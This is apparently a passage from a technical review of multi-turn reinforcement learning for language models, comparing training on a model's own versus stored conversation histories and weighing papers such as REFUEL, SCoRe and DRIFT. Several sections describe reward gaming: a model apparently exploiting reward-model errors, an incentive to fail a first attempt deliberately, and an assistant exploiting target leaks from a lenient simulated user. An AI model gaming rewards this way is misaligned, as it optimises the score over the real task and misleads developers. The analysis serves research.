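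With 500 conversations, the standard error of a win rate at one turn is about 2.2 points. For the five-turn average it is between 1.0 and 2.2, depending on how often GPT-4 picks the same model at every turn of a conversation. The difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 3.2 points, or somewhat less because all models received the same prompts, so no single gain of 2.7 points is convincing. The agreement between algorithms is better evidence, since own histories helped in all four like-for-like comparisons, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. But the paper gives only one result per method, so it is unclear how much a second training run would differ.

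Gao and colleagues go further and state that methods using histories the model generates itself "consistently outperform" those using stored ones. RLOO's results contradict this, since it reached 48.0 percent with its own histories and training on only the last turn, but 50.2 percent with stored histories and training on all turns. For REBEL, the same two arrangements tied. A developer who can fix only one of the two problems therefore can't assume that the histories should come first.

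The gains are also modest compared with those from a better starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-it, Meta's next release of the same size, averaged 55.4 percent without any of this training, and Llama-3.1-70B-it averaged 61.2. The paper claims that REFUEL outperforms the 70B model in long dialogues because it scored higher at turn 4 (57.2 to 53.0) and turn 5 (58.6 to 55.4). Those leads are little more than one standard error, and GPT-4 never compared the two models directly.

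### Which turns improve

Under covariate shift, own histories should raise the average win rate, making no difference at turn 1 and helping more as the conversation goes on. The next table shows the win rate with own histories minus the win rate with stored histories.

| Comparison | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, last turn | −2.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
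| DPO, last turn | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| REBEL, last turn | −4.8 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| REBEL, all turns | −3.1 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

The results fit covariate shift well. On average, training on a model's own conversation histories lowers its score by 2.4 points at turn 1 and raises it by more than 5 points at turns 4 and 5. At turn 1, REFUEL scored 55.2 percent, while REBEL with stored histories and last-turn training scored 60.0 percent, the highest of any trained model.

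The lengths of the training conversations could also produce this pattern. Long conversations are rare in UltraInteract, the source of the stored histories. In last-turn training with stored histories, 54 percent of the examples had one turn and only 3 percent had five. When the learner held its own conversations, Gao and colleagues sampled the lengths evenly, so each made up 20 percent. In training on all turns, about 72 percent of the examples with stored histories concerned the first reply, compared with about 46 percent for REFUEL. Turns 4 and 5 together made up about 3 and 13 percent, respectively. The models trained on stored histories thus had more practice at first replies and much less at late ones, and they also do better at first replies and worse at late ones. Drawing equal numbers of stored conversations of each length would have shown whether length explains the pattern.

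This also suggests why REFUEL is weaker at turn 1. REBEL with own histories and last-turn training also scored 55.2 percent at turn 1, even though it doesn't look ahead, so the weakness probably doesn't come from training on final rewards, which might favor later turns over immediate appeal.

Stored and own histories differ in their user messages as well as their assistant messages. Stored histories contain the user messages from UltraInteract, while own histories contain messages written by Llama-3.1-70B-it, which also played the user in the test. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model getting used to this simulated user. The simulated user is also undemanding. It is prompted to state the question it would ask next, so it mostly moves the conversation along and has little reason to complain about an earlier answer.

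It is also unclear what GPT-4 was rewarding. Gao and colleagues looked at sample conversations and found REFUEL's replies the most concise. The other models tended to solve the problem from scratch at each turn, while REFUEL built on its earlier work. In one sample, about tiling a floor, REFUEL wrongly converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm and calculates the area from that. Building on earlier replies makes a conversation pleasant to read but also carries such mistakes forward, and the win rate doesn't measure correctness separately.

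### Questions fixed in advance

Gao and colleagues' second experiment takes the user's questions from existing conversations, which is less realistic but removes the two confounding differences. All methods receive the same user messages, and the paper lists a single mix of lengths for each dataset. GPT-4 again judged 500 conversations per model against the original, this time judging each conversation as a whole.

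| Training data | Anthropic, RLOO | Anthropic, REBEL | UltraInteract, RLOO | UltraInteract, REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn, stored histories | 74.5 | 79.6 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Last turn, own histories | 75.0 | 80.2 | 70.2 | 73.4 |
| All turns, stored histories | 76.2 | 78.6 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| All turns, own histories (REFUEL) | – | 82.8 | – | 79.6 |

REFUEL has the highest win rate on both datasets. When models trained only on the last turn, using histories the model generated itself added only about half a point on Anthropic's conversations and 3 points on UltraInteract, where one result has a standard error of about 2. When models trained on all turns with REBEL, using these histories added 4.2 points on Anthropic's conversations.

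The 45-point gap on UltraInteract should not count as a measure of covariate shift. Both models trained on all turns with stored histories scored far below the original model there, although the same setup worked well on Anthropic's data. Something else probably went wrong in training. Gao and colleagues do not mention the drop when they discuss these results.

On UltraInteract, the reward model scored last-turn REBEL higher when it was trained on stored histories (0.93) than on its own (0.82), and the order was the same for RLOO, but GPT-4 preferred the models trained on their own histories. The REBEL model trained on stored histories had also moved about twice as far from the original model, with a KL divergence of 122 compared with 63. GPT-4 may have ranked it lower because it exploited errors in the reward model, rather than because its own conversations differed from those it was trained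 on.

### Interactive training on a small model

Wang and colleagues compared static-context and interactive training on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. In one task, the assistant helps a simulated student with a hard mathematics problem, and a language model checks the final answer. In the other, it helps a user write a document, which is scored by BLEU. They trained the assistant with GRPO for 10 steps on the mathematics task and 20 on the document task. In interactive training, it held 32 conversations for each prompt.

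The logs for static training came from conversations in which Qwen3-235B played the user. Interactive training used the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the simulated user, at first guided only by a prompt. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned this simulator on conversations and trained the assistant with the new version.

| Training of the assistant | Mathematics (accuracy) | Editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
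| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Static context | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Interactive, prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Interactive, fine-tuned simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs with different random seeds, each tested on 200 problems. The untrained model's results also vary, which can only come from the testing, so it is unclear whether the other models were retrained for each run or only retested.

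With the prompted simulator, interactive training raised mathematics accuracy by 4.3 points over static training, about twice the standard error, which is weak evidence with three runs. The editing score fell from 33.8 to 26.1, about six times the standard error of the difference, leaving the model worse than with no training. Averaged over the two tasks, interactive training with this simulator scored lower than static training (57.7 versus 59.4). Wang and colleagues cite only the mathematics result when they conclude that interactive training beats static training.

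They attribute the failure to sycophancy, because a prompted simulator accepts bad work and the assistant learns to exploit this. But the reward depended on the target text, not on the simulator's approval. Leaks, which they also mention, explain the failure better. The simulator sees the target, and a prompted one tends to give parts of it away. An assistant can score well in training by using these leaks, and then fail with a user who doesn't reveal the target.

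Fine-tuning the simulator solved the problem, but the paper misleadingly describes this step as aligning the simulator with "real human multi-turn interactions". The fine-tuning data were 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 editing conversations between Qwen3-235B and the untrained Gemma model. In the final test, Qwen3-235B also judged the mathematics answers and played the user, so fine-tuning made the training user more like the test user. The results show that this match matters a great deal, but they provide no evidence about human users.

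The fairest test of the histories compares static training with interactive training that uses the fine-tuned simulator, because in both the user's messages come from Qwen3-235B or an imitation of it. Interactive training scored 6.5 points higher in mathematics and 0.8 points higher in editing, but only the mathematics gain is well beyond the variation between runs. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the histories, because only interactive training gives earlier replies credit for the final result.

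The paper's examples also cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' explanation that interactive training teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes. Of the 200 mathematics problems, they examined the 29 that the untrained model got wrong and the trained model got right. The trained model solved 62 percent of them directly, and in another 24 percent it read a complicated expression correctly at the first attempt. One problem asks where the function $\sqrt{\sqrt{x^2-16}-3}$ is defined. The untrained model merged the two subtractions into $x^2 - 19$ and repeated the error through several corrections by the user. The trained model never made the error, so it had no mistake to recover from. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points, or about 18 problems, which implies that the trained model also failed on about 11 problems that the untrained model had solved.

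Reinforcement learning on about 3,000 mathematics problems would be expected to improve first answers with or without a conversation. Separating the two explanations would require training another copy on the same problems in a single turn. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports a control of this kind for Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model did worse in multi-turn tests when its training data had no simulated conversations. This shows that practice in conversation is useful, but not that the learner has to write the histories. Wang and colleagues also kept the maximum conversation length fixed, so their experiments do not test the quadratic growth in their Theorem 3.1.

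### Correcting one's own mistakes

An older experiment tests recovery directly. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gave Google's Gemini models two attempts at each problem. After every first attempt, right or wrong, the model received the same message, a warning that there might be an error and a request to correct it if so. The conversation has two assistant turns and no real user, and the first attempt is the history for the second.

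Before Gemini 1.5 Flash was trained to correct itself, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.6 percent on the first attempt to 41.4 percent on the second, mostly because it changed correct answers to wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues tried two ways of fine-tuning the model on examples of good corrections. In STaR, the model attempts corrections and is trained on the successful ones. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem and presents the right one as the correction.

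| Method | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 |
| STaR, with examples of right answers left alone | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |

Covariate shift was one reason for the poor results. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model became slightly better at correcting the original model's first attempts at new problems, but worse at correcting its own. A change in how hard its own errors were to fix probably doesn't explain the difference, because its first-attempt accuracy hardly changed (52.6 to 52.4 percent).

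Programming tests with Gemini 1.0 Pro show the same contrast more clearly. Pair-SFT and SCoRe, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, did almost equally well at repairing stored faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2. Pair-SFT raised the share repaired from 47.3 to 59.8 percent, and SCoRe raised it to 60.6 percent. But when each model revised its own programs on HumanEval, a different set of problems, accuracy fell by 1.8 points between attempts with Pair-SFT and rose by 12.2 points with SCoRe.

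The other reason, which would remain even if the model wrote every first attempt itself, is that the fine-tuned models learned to change little or nothing at the second attempt. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts had the same result, as both attempts improved but the gap between them stayed the same. In training, a model can earn the same reward by learning to correct itself or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, and repeating is easier to learn.

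SCoRe addresses this in two stages, both with self-generated first attempts. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and applies a strong KL penalty that holds first attempts close to those of the original model. The model cannot improve its score by answering better at once, so it has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the correctness of the two attempts (0 or 1), the total is

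$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Without the bonus, fixing a wrong answer and spoiling a right one both earn 1 point. With $\alpha = 2$, fixing earns 3 and spoiling earns −1.

Two right answers earn only 2 points, so when $\alpha$ is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a model could earn more by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. This doesn't seem to have happened, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0 percent both with and without the bonus.

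Removing the first stage cut the improvement between attempts from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. These differences are small for a test of 500 problems. Training on single attempts made a clearer difference, with accuracy falling from 61.8 percent on the first attempt to 59.4 percent on the second. Much of SCoRe's advantage over the untrained model came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did this to 1.4 percent of all answers, compared with 15.8 percent for the untrained model, while the share it corrected rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent.

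Kumar and colleagues also supplemented fresh histories in some experiments, adding first attempts by the original model to the second stage. This helped substantially, especially when data were limited. The Gemini 1.5 models are long out of date, and SCoRe is now mainly a baseline for newer methods such as *DRIFT*. But its programming result is still among the most direct evidence that a model's skill at repairing another model's mistakes may not carry over to its own. SCoRe also shows that training a model on its own histories is not enough if the reward lets the model ignore them.

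### When the teacher's histories work better

More recent comparisons with tool-using agents show that training a model on histories it produced itself can also do harm. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model to match a teacher. The student writes an action, such as a search query or a piece of code, and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. In the standard version, the student also produces the history by working with the tools, while in the paper's version, ReOPD, the history comes from a stored run by the teacher. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3 models.

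| Task | Teacher | Student | Student's histories | Teacher's histories (ReOPD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4B | 4B | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 4B | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 4B | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 8B | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search | 4B | 4B | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search | 8B | 4B | 39.1 | 39.0 |

Training on the teacher's histories worked better for mathematics and equally well for search. It also needed no tool calls, and each rollout was at least four times faster.

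Liao and colleagues explain this with a bound on how far the training objective can be from the ideal one. Let $\rho_h$ be the distribution of training histories at turn $h$, and let $\Delta_h$ be its distance from the student's own histories, measured as before by adding up absolute differences. Let $\varepsilon_h(s)$ be the error that comes from using the teacher's advice after history $s$ in place of perfect advice. If the training loss is at most $B$, then

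$$\text{error} \leq \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big( B\,\Delta_h + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_h}\big[\varepsilon_h(s)\big] \Big)$$

Training on the model's own conversation histories makes the first term zero. But these histories may contain mistakes that the teacher would never have made, and the teacher may give poor advice after them, which increases the second term.

One of their experiments supports this explanation. They kept an 8B teacher as the source of advice and varied only which model wrote the histories. The student did best with the teacher's own histories, and histories by larger or stronger models made it worse. If only the quality of the histories mattered, the stronger models' histories should have helped.

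The accuracy figures call for some caution. Part of ReOPD's lead may come from how it weights training steps, not from who wrote the histories. It gives each step 0.6 times the weight of the one before, while the standard version weights all steps equally, and Liao and colleagues found that favouring early steps improved ReOPD. Half of the 2.7-point gain with the 8B teacher comes from a single contest with 30 problems. For the 4B student, the benefit was smallest with the 30B teacher, so the results don't support Liao and colleagues' claim that the benefit grows with the gap between teacher and student.

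As in the REFUEL experiment, who wrote the replies mattered more than who wrote the histories. A student fine-tuned to copy the 4B teacher's stored runs, including the actions, scored 46.1 percent in mathematics, 11 points lower than ReOPD. Both methods used the teacher's histories, but in ReOPD the student wrote the action and the teacher graded it token by token.

These results seem to conflict with the DAgger experiments on software repair, where students gained from their own histories. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile them. In agents that shop, do office work or use other tools, it separately varies whether the teacher or the student writes the history, and which of them writes the current action up to the token being trained. All four combinations start from the same student and use the same tasks and number of examples. Student histories generally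 raised the success rate when the teacher wrote the action, but consistently lowered it when the student did. With teacher histories, who wrote the action made little difference (at most 1.9 points).

In the software experiments, the student wrote the histories and the teacher wrote the actions that followed, which works best here. In the standard version that Liao and colleagues tested, the student wrote both, so the teacher had to give advice partway through an action it would not have started, after a history it would not have produced. REFUEL avoids this problem because it has no teacher, but its reward model may be just as unreliable on unfamiliar conversations.

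## Whether stored conversations can be made to work

In the experiments above, training on a learner's own histories usually gained only a few points, and it requires new conversations throughout training. Stored conversations take fewer resources, and a developer can generate them in parallel, inspect them and reuse them. If the starting model wrote them, they also contain its mistakes. Wang and colleagues' argument that static-context training never teaches recovery depends on the logged histories being perfect, so it doesn't apply to these conversations.

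The best results for stored histories come from program repair. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a reference model make 16 attempts at each programming problem. In each attempt, the model wrote up to three programs and saw the result of one failed test after each program. They kept some of the attempts that included a correct program and cut them off at each turn to produce partial histories. The learner wrote only the next program for each history, and hidden tests scored it immediately. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, accuracy rose by 9.0 points to 31.7 percent for R1-Distill 8B and by 6.2 points to 38.5 percent for Qwen3 8B. These results at least matched those of two methods that trained on fresh multi-turn attempts. Both models also kept improving their programs beyond the three turns they had trained on.

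Stored histories work unusually well for program repair because every program gets its own score, and a bad program does little lasting damage when the next can start from scratch. If an assistant moves the wrong meeting with Sam, the mistake is harder to undo, since the user gets it fixed only 20 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues also prove that scores on stored histories stay close to the true ones if the learner stays close to the reference policy. With three turns, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.01 per reply, the average reward per turn is off by at most about 0.07. At a divergence of 2, the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than that. The divergence for a reply containing a long program can easily exceed 2, so the ease of starting again probably explains the results better than the theorem does.

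### Importance weighting

If a reply affects later turns, a developer has to correct for the difference between the stored conversations and the learner's own. Importance weighting counts a stored conversation more heavily if the learner would have produced it more often than the reference policy did. Let $\tau$ be a whole conversation, $R(\tau)$ its reward, and $p_\pi(\tau)$ its probability when policy $\pi$ plays the assistant. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, start from a standard identity:

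$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\right], \qquad \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)}$$

The users' messages are equally likely under both policies, so their probabilities cancel and the developer doesn't need a model of the user. In the two-turn example, each stored conversation with a flawed first reply gets a weight of 6 and each of the others gets a weight of 0.74, which makes the weighted average equal to the learner's true score.

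The weights become unmanageable because they multiply across turns. If the learner is 1.5 times as likely as the reference policy to give each reply, the conversation's weight is 7.6 after 5 turns and about 3,300 after 20. A few conversations can therefore dominate the average. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two replies with equal probability at every turn, and the learner chooses the first 75 percent of the time. The weight for one turn is either 1.5 or 0.5, and its average square is 1.25. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of stored conversations by the average squared weight of a whole conversation to estimate how many fresh ones they are worth. A thousand stored conversations are worth about 330 fresh ones at 5 turns and about 12 at 20 turns.

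A real conversation has far more than two possible replies. In a 100-token reply, if the learner is 1 percent more likely to produce each token, the ratio for the whole reply is 2.7. PPO and GRPO limit the effect of each token's ratio, which reduces the noise but introduces bias. They also apply the ratio only to the token they are training, so it doesn't correct for a change in the histories. If people or a commercial model wrote the stored replies, the developer may not know their original probabilities.

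### Methods that avoid the ratios

Several offline methods train on stored conversations without multiplying ratios. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) learns value functions from the data and uses them to adjust the token probabilities of a model trained to imitate the data. An extra loss term keeps the Q-values conservative.

DMPO, from *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), extends DPO to pairs of whole conversations. It adds up the log ratios of all the replies, giving later turns less weight. It is meant to make the learner's histories and actions match an expert's, so that a learner that has strayed returns to the expert's path. But the loss is computed only on stored histories, so the learner's behavior on other histories depends on how well it generalizes. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) still uses DMPO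 to train agents that work in a command-line terminal.

In some settings, it is hardly possible to collect new conversations. Lin, Wang and Yan (*Reward-on-the-Line*, 2025) trained agents on records of US Supreme Court proceedings and of bargaining on Craigslist. They adjusted the rewards according to how much several models agreed on the next action, and reported less distribution shift and better performance in new dialogues.

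Mukherjee and colleagues replace the ratio $u$ in the identity with $1 + \ln u$, which is never larger. If rewards are not negative, this gives a lower bound on the learner's expected reward. The only part that depends on the learner is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(\tau) \sum_{h=1}^{H} \ln \pi(y_h \mid s_h)\right]$$

To maximize the bound, the learner imitates every assistant reply in a stored conversation, weighted by the conversation's final reward. The bound is exact only when the learner matches the reference policy. When the ratio between the two policies is 7.6, for example, the bound replaces it with 3.0. The weights also depend on the reward scale. If poor conversations score 9 and good ones 10, the learner imitates both almost equally. A second version therefore standardizes the rewards across three conversations about the same task.

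The tests of both versions used three-turn conversations in which a scripted teacher asks Llama-3.1-8B to solve a problem, tells it to think harder, and then asks for a final answer. The standardized version was the most accurate method in 7 of 12 comparisons with DPO and with imitation of the best conversations. In one test on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, accuracy rose from 28 to 70 percent. But GPT-4o's overall rating of the conversations, which served as the training reward, fell from 5.9 to 5.6 out of 10. All the trained models used the same stored conversations, so the experiment doesn't show whether fresh ones would have worked better.

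### DRIFT: weighting conversations by their outcome

Mu, Lin and colleagues make that comparison in *DRIFT*. Their main online baseline is UFO, a method from Liu, Wang and colleagues' *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (2025). UFO uses PPO to train a model on problems it may attempt several times, with a fixed message such as "try again" after each wrong answer. Liu and colleagues developed it after finding that when a model trained on single attempts failed a problem five times, it gave the same answer every time in about 70 percent of cases.

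DRIFT uses the same kind of feedback but generates all the conversations before training:

1. For each problem, sample 16 conversations from the reference policy, which is also the starting model. Each conversation ends at the first correct answer or after five attempts.
2. Calculate a return $R(\tau)$ for each conversation. A correct answer at attempt $L$ earns $0.9^{L-1}$, and a penalty of up to 0.4 discourages repeated answers.
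3. Calculate $e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$ with $\beta = 0.1$, and divide it by its average over the 16 conversations. The result is the conversation's weight.
4. Fine-tune the model on the last reply of each conversation, multiplying the loss by the weight.

The weight comes from the KL-penalized objective of RLHF, applied to whole conversations. As with single replies in DPO, the solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales the results. This gives the target distribution $p^\star$:

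$$p^\star(\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R(\tau)/\beta}\big]$$

The learner should imitate conversations from $p^\star$, but only conversations from $p_{\text{ref}}$ are available. Importance weighting bridges the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p^\star}\big[-\ln p_\pi(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{R(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}\,\big(-\ln p_\pi(\tau)\big)\right]$$

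This weight depends only on the return, so it doesn't multiply over turns or change as the learner trains. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses weights relative to a fixed target, for a different kind of language model, and reports stable training with up to 24 updates on the same batch.

Suppose there are only four conversations about a problem, with no repeated answers. Three succeed, at the first, second and fifth attempts, and one fails. Their weights are 2.86, 1.05, 0.09 and 0.0001, so the model mostly imitates quick successes. But if every conversation about a problem fails, the weights still average 1 and the model learns from wrong final answers. With 16 conversations per problem, every conversation failed for 5.8 percent of problems.

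The algorithm departs from the derivation by training only on the last reply in each conversation. Every earlier reply in these conversations is wrong, and Mu and colleagues found that training on them as well lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They call this change an approximation. Exact equivalence with the RLHF objective also requires a network that can represent $p^\star$.

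They trained on mathematics problems and tested on three mathematics and three general benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of questions solved within five attempts.

| Model | Untrained | Equal weights | UFO | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.4 | 54.9 | 60.2 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.1 | 50.0 | 56.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 65.6 | 67.9 | 68.3 |

DRIFT and UFO are effectively tied. The limited number of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, which is more than any of the three differences between the two methods. The general benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so a model with five attempts is certain to solve a four-option question if it never repeats an option. On one chemistry question, the UFO model repeated only one option and reached the right answer on its fifth attempt, with almost the same reasoning every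 time. In mathematics, where elimination is much less useful, DRIFT led by 1.0 point with Qwen2.5-3B and by 1.3 with Llama.

The equal-weights version used the same conversations as DRIFT, including the failures, which made up about a quarter of the sample. Some of DRIFT's lead over it may therefore come from ignoring failures, which a simple filter could also do. In the closest test of such a filter, models trained to imitate only successful second attempts averaged 55.1 percent with Qwen2.5-3B and 52.5 percent with Llama. But that test allowed only two attempts in training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

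### What new conversations still add

Mu and colleagues measured the total GPU time used for training, including the time spent generating conversations. Allowing more attempts added little to DRIFT's GPU time, which stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, but made UFO much slower. DRIFT's 200 updates, with 128 examples each, use up to 25,600 conversations, as many as UFO generates with the settings in Liu and colleagues' paper. But DRIFT can generate them all in advance, whereas UFO has to generate a new batch before every update.

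Refreshing the conversations once, halfway through training, added only 0.7 points to the 3B model's average. Switching from DRIFT to UFO at that point worked better, reaching about 62.5 percent with the same total number of updates. Starting with equal weights and then switching to UFO was no better than using UFO throughout.

Studies of single-turn training also find that old data remain useful for a while. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), models trained on mathematics problems for 4,096 updates. Average accuracy was 47.3 percent when they generated new answers every 512 updates, 48.0 percent at every 1,024, and 46.1 percent at every 2,048. But in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for all three algorithms when the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. How long data stay useful therefore depends on the training method, and neither study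 involved histories that the learner could change.

Stored conversations also limit what a model can learn, because reweighting them cannot raise the probability of a reply that never occurs in them. Rare replies are almost as hard to learn. Suppose one reply always succeeds but the reference policy gives it once in 1,000 conversations, while its other replies succeed half the time. Imitating the successful conversations raises the probability of the good reply to about 2 in 1,000. Ten rounds of this, with new conversations each time, would raise it to about 51 percent.

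### Lucky users

DRIFT's simulated user always responds to a wrong answer the same way. Real users vary, and weighting a whole conversation by its outcome also rewards the user's part in it. In the meeting example, a guess about which meeting the user means is right half the time. Among successful conversations that begin with a guess, the guess is right 83 percent of the time. A model trained on these conversations can copy the guess but, as *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) puts it, "cannot re-create the luck".

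If the reward is only success or failure, luck slows learning but doesn't reverse it. Russo proves that a model that exactly imitates the replies in successful conversations never does worse than the policy that produced them. If that policy guesses 60 percent of the time and asks 40 percent, 51 percent of its successes begin with a guess. Imitating them therefore reduces guessing to 51 percent and raises the success rate from 70.0 to 72.1 percent.

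Exponential weights can make the model worse when rewards are graded. Suppose a user asks for a speech without saying what kind. A plain speech always scores 0.6. A comic one scores 1 for the 30 percent of users who wanted one and 0 for everyone else. The reference policy writes each kind half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1, as in DRIFT.

| | Plain speech | Comic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.30 |
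| Average of $e^{R/\beta}$ | 403 | 6,609 |
| Probability before training | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after training | 5.8% | 94.2% |

Training lowers the average score from 0.45 to 0.32 because almost everyone who receives a comic speech in the weighted data wanted one, while 70 percent of real users do not want one. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses exact averages. Weighting each speech by $e^{Q/\beta}$ instead, where $Q$ is its average score, would make the model write the plain speech 95 percent of the time.

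*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes how Decision Transformers, which predict the action that would accompany a chosen return, can pick poor actions that earned high returns by luck. The paper lists conversation among the tasks where chance matters. In its gambling game, one action always earns 1, while the other two are bets that lose money on average. The Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, because some of the high returns in its data came from winning bets. The paper's method, ESPER, averaged 1.0. It groups games so that a game's group doesn't reveal how chance turned out, then replaces each game's return with its group's average. Such groups would be harder to form in dialogue, because the same history rarely occurs twice.

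A simpler remedy, which follows from Russo's analysis, is to treat a score of 0.6 as a 60 percent chance of being labelled a success, and then imitate the successes. This raises the plain speech's probability to 67 percent and the average score to 0.50. On average, it is equivalent to weighting conversations by their scores, as Mukherjee and colleagues do. Keeping only conversations above a score threshold is riskier. In one of Russo's examples, moderately high thresholds sped up learning, but very high ones favoured actions with volatile results.

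Selecting successful conversations can also cause covariate shift by changing the mix of user messages. When the assistant asks which meeting the user means, 10 percent of users answer unclearly, but those answers appear in only 4.7 percent of the successful conversations that begin with that question. The model is therefore trained on unclear answers less than half as often as users give them. This shift doesn't arise when the conversation history fully determines the user's message, as with DRIFT's fixed feedback.

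### When stored data should be enough

Stored conversations are most likely to suffice if the starting model or a similar one wrote them and they include both its usual mistakes and successful recoveries. Good replies also have to be common enough to learn from. A reply that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would appear only about 26 times in 25,600. The responses to the model's replies should be predictable, or the training method has to average over them. Finally, either the model should be able to repair a bad reply easily later in the conversation, or conversations should be short enough for a developer to trace their outcomes to individual replies.

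Program repair and mathematics with an automatic checker largely meet these conditions. Open-ended conversation with people usually does not. Mu and colleagues leave it and long-term planning to future work. Even in a suitable task, the model's conversation histories can move away from the stored ones as the model improves. A developer can check for this by testing the trained model in fresh conversations. Four hundred would measure its success rate to within about 5 percentage points, enough to detect the 14-point gap in the two-turn example, but not the gains of 2 or 3 points in the REFUEL experiment.

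## The user in training: simulators, real people and incentives to influence them

Stored conversations already contain real users' messages, but a learner that produces its own histories needs a source of user replies. In most experiments, another language model provides them. The assistant's turns in the training histories then match those in use, but the user's turns may not, which would be a second mismatch.

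### How errors in a simulator add up

In Theorem 3.2, Wang and colleagues bound the effect of an unrealistic simulator. Let $T$ be the distribution of real users' answers, as before, and $T_{\text{sim}}$ the simulator's. The simulator's error at turn $h$ is the difference between the two, averaged over the histories and replies that arise when policy $\pi$ talks to real users:

$$\xi_h = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\pi},\; y \sim \pi}\sum_x \big|T(x \mid s,y) - T_{\text{sim}}(x \mid s,y)\big|$$

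If the reward at each turn is at most $R_{\max}$ in size, the policy's expected total reward with real users differs from its expected total with the simulator by a limited amount:

$$\big|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big| \leq R_{\max} \sum_{h=1}^{H} (H-h+1)\,\xi_h$$

The proof is the same as for Theorem 3.1, with the roles of user and assistant exchanged. The same assistant talks to both kinds of user, so its replies can't widen the gap between the two sets of histories, but each user message can. An error at turn 1 therefore counts $H$ times. As with Theorem 3.1, the growth is quadratic in $H$ only if there is a reward at every turn.

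The bound is also as loose as its counterpart, because it counts harmless differences in wording as errors. It assumes that real and simulated conversations open the same way, but in Wang and colleagues' training the simulator wrote the opening message too.

In their example, the assistant proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject it and ask for a revision, but a model simulating the user may accept it and compliment the assistant.

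A lenient simulator can hide most of the difference between a good reply and a bad one. In the example of the two meetings with Sam, asking which one the user means has a Q-value of 0.85 and guessing has 0.60. Suppose the reward is 1 if the user ends up satisfied, and real users are satisfied only if the right meeting has moved. If the simulated user is also satisfied with 80 percent of the failures, the values become 0.97 and 0.92. Asking is still better, but by 0.05 instead of 0.25, and the learner needs about 160 conversations with each opening to detect the difference, compared with 24 before. If the reward also deducts 0.06 for the extra turn, guessing scores higher in training even though asking is still better with real users.

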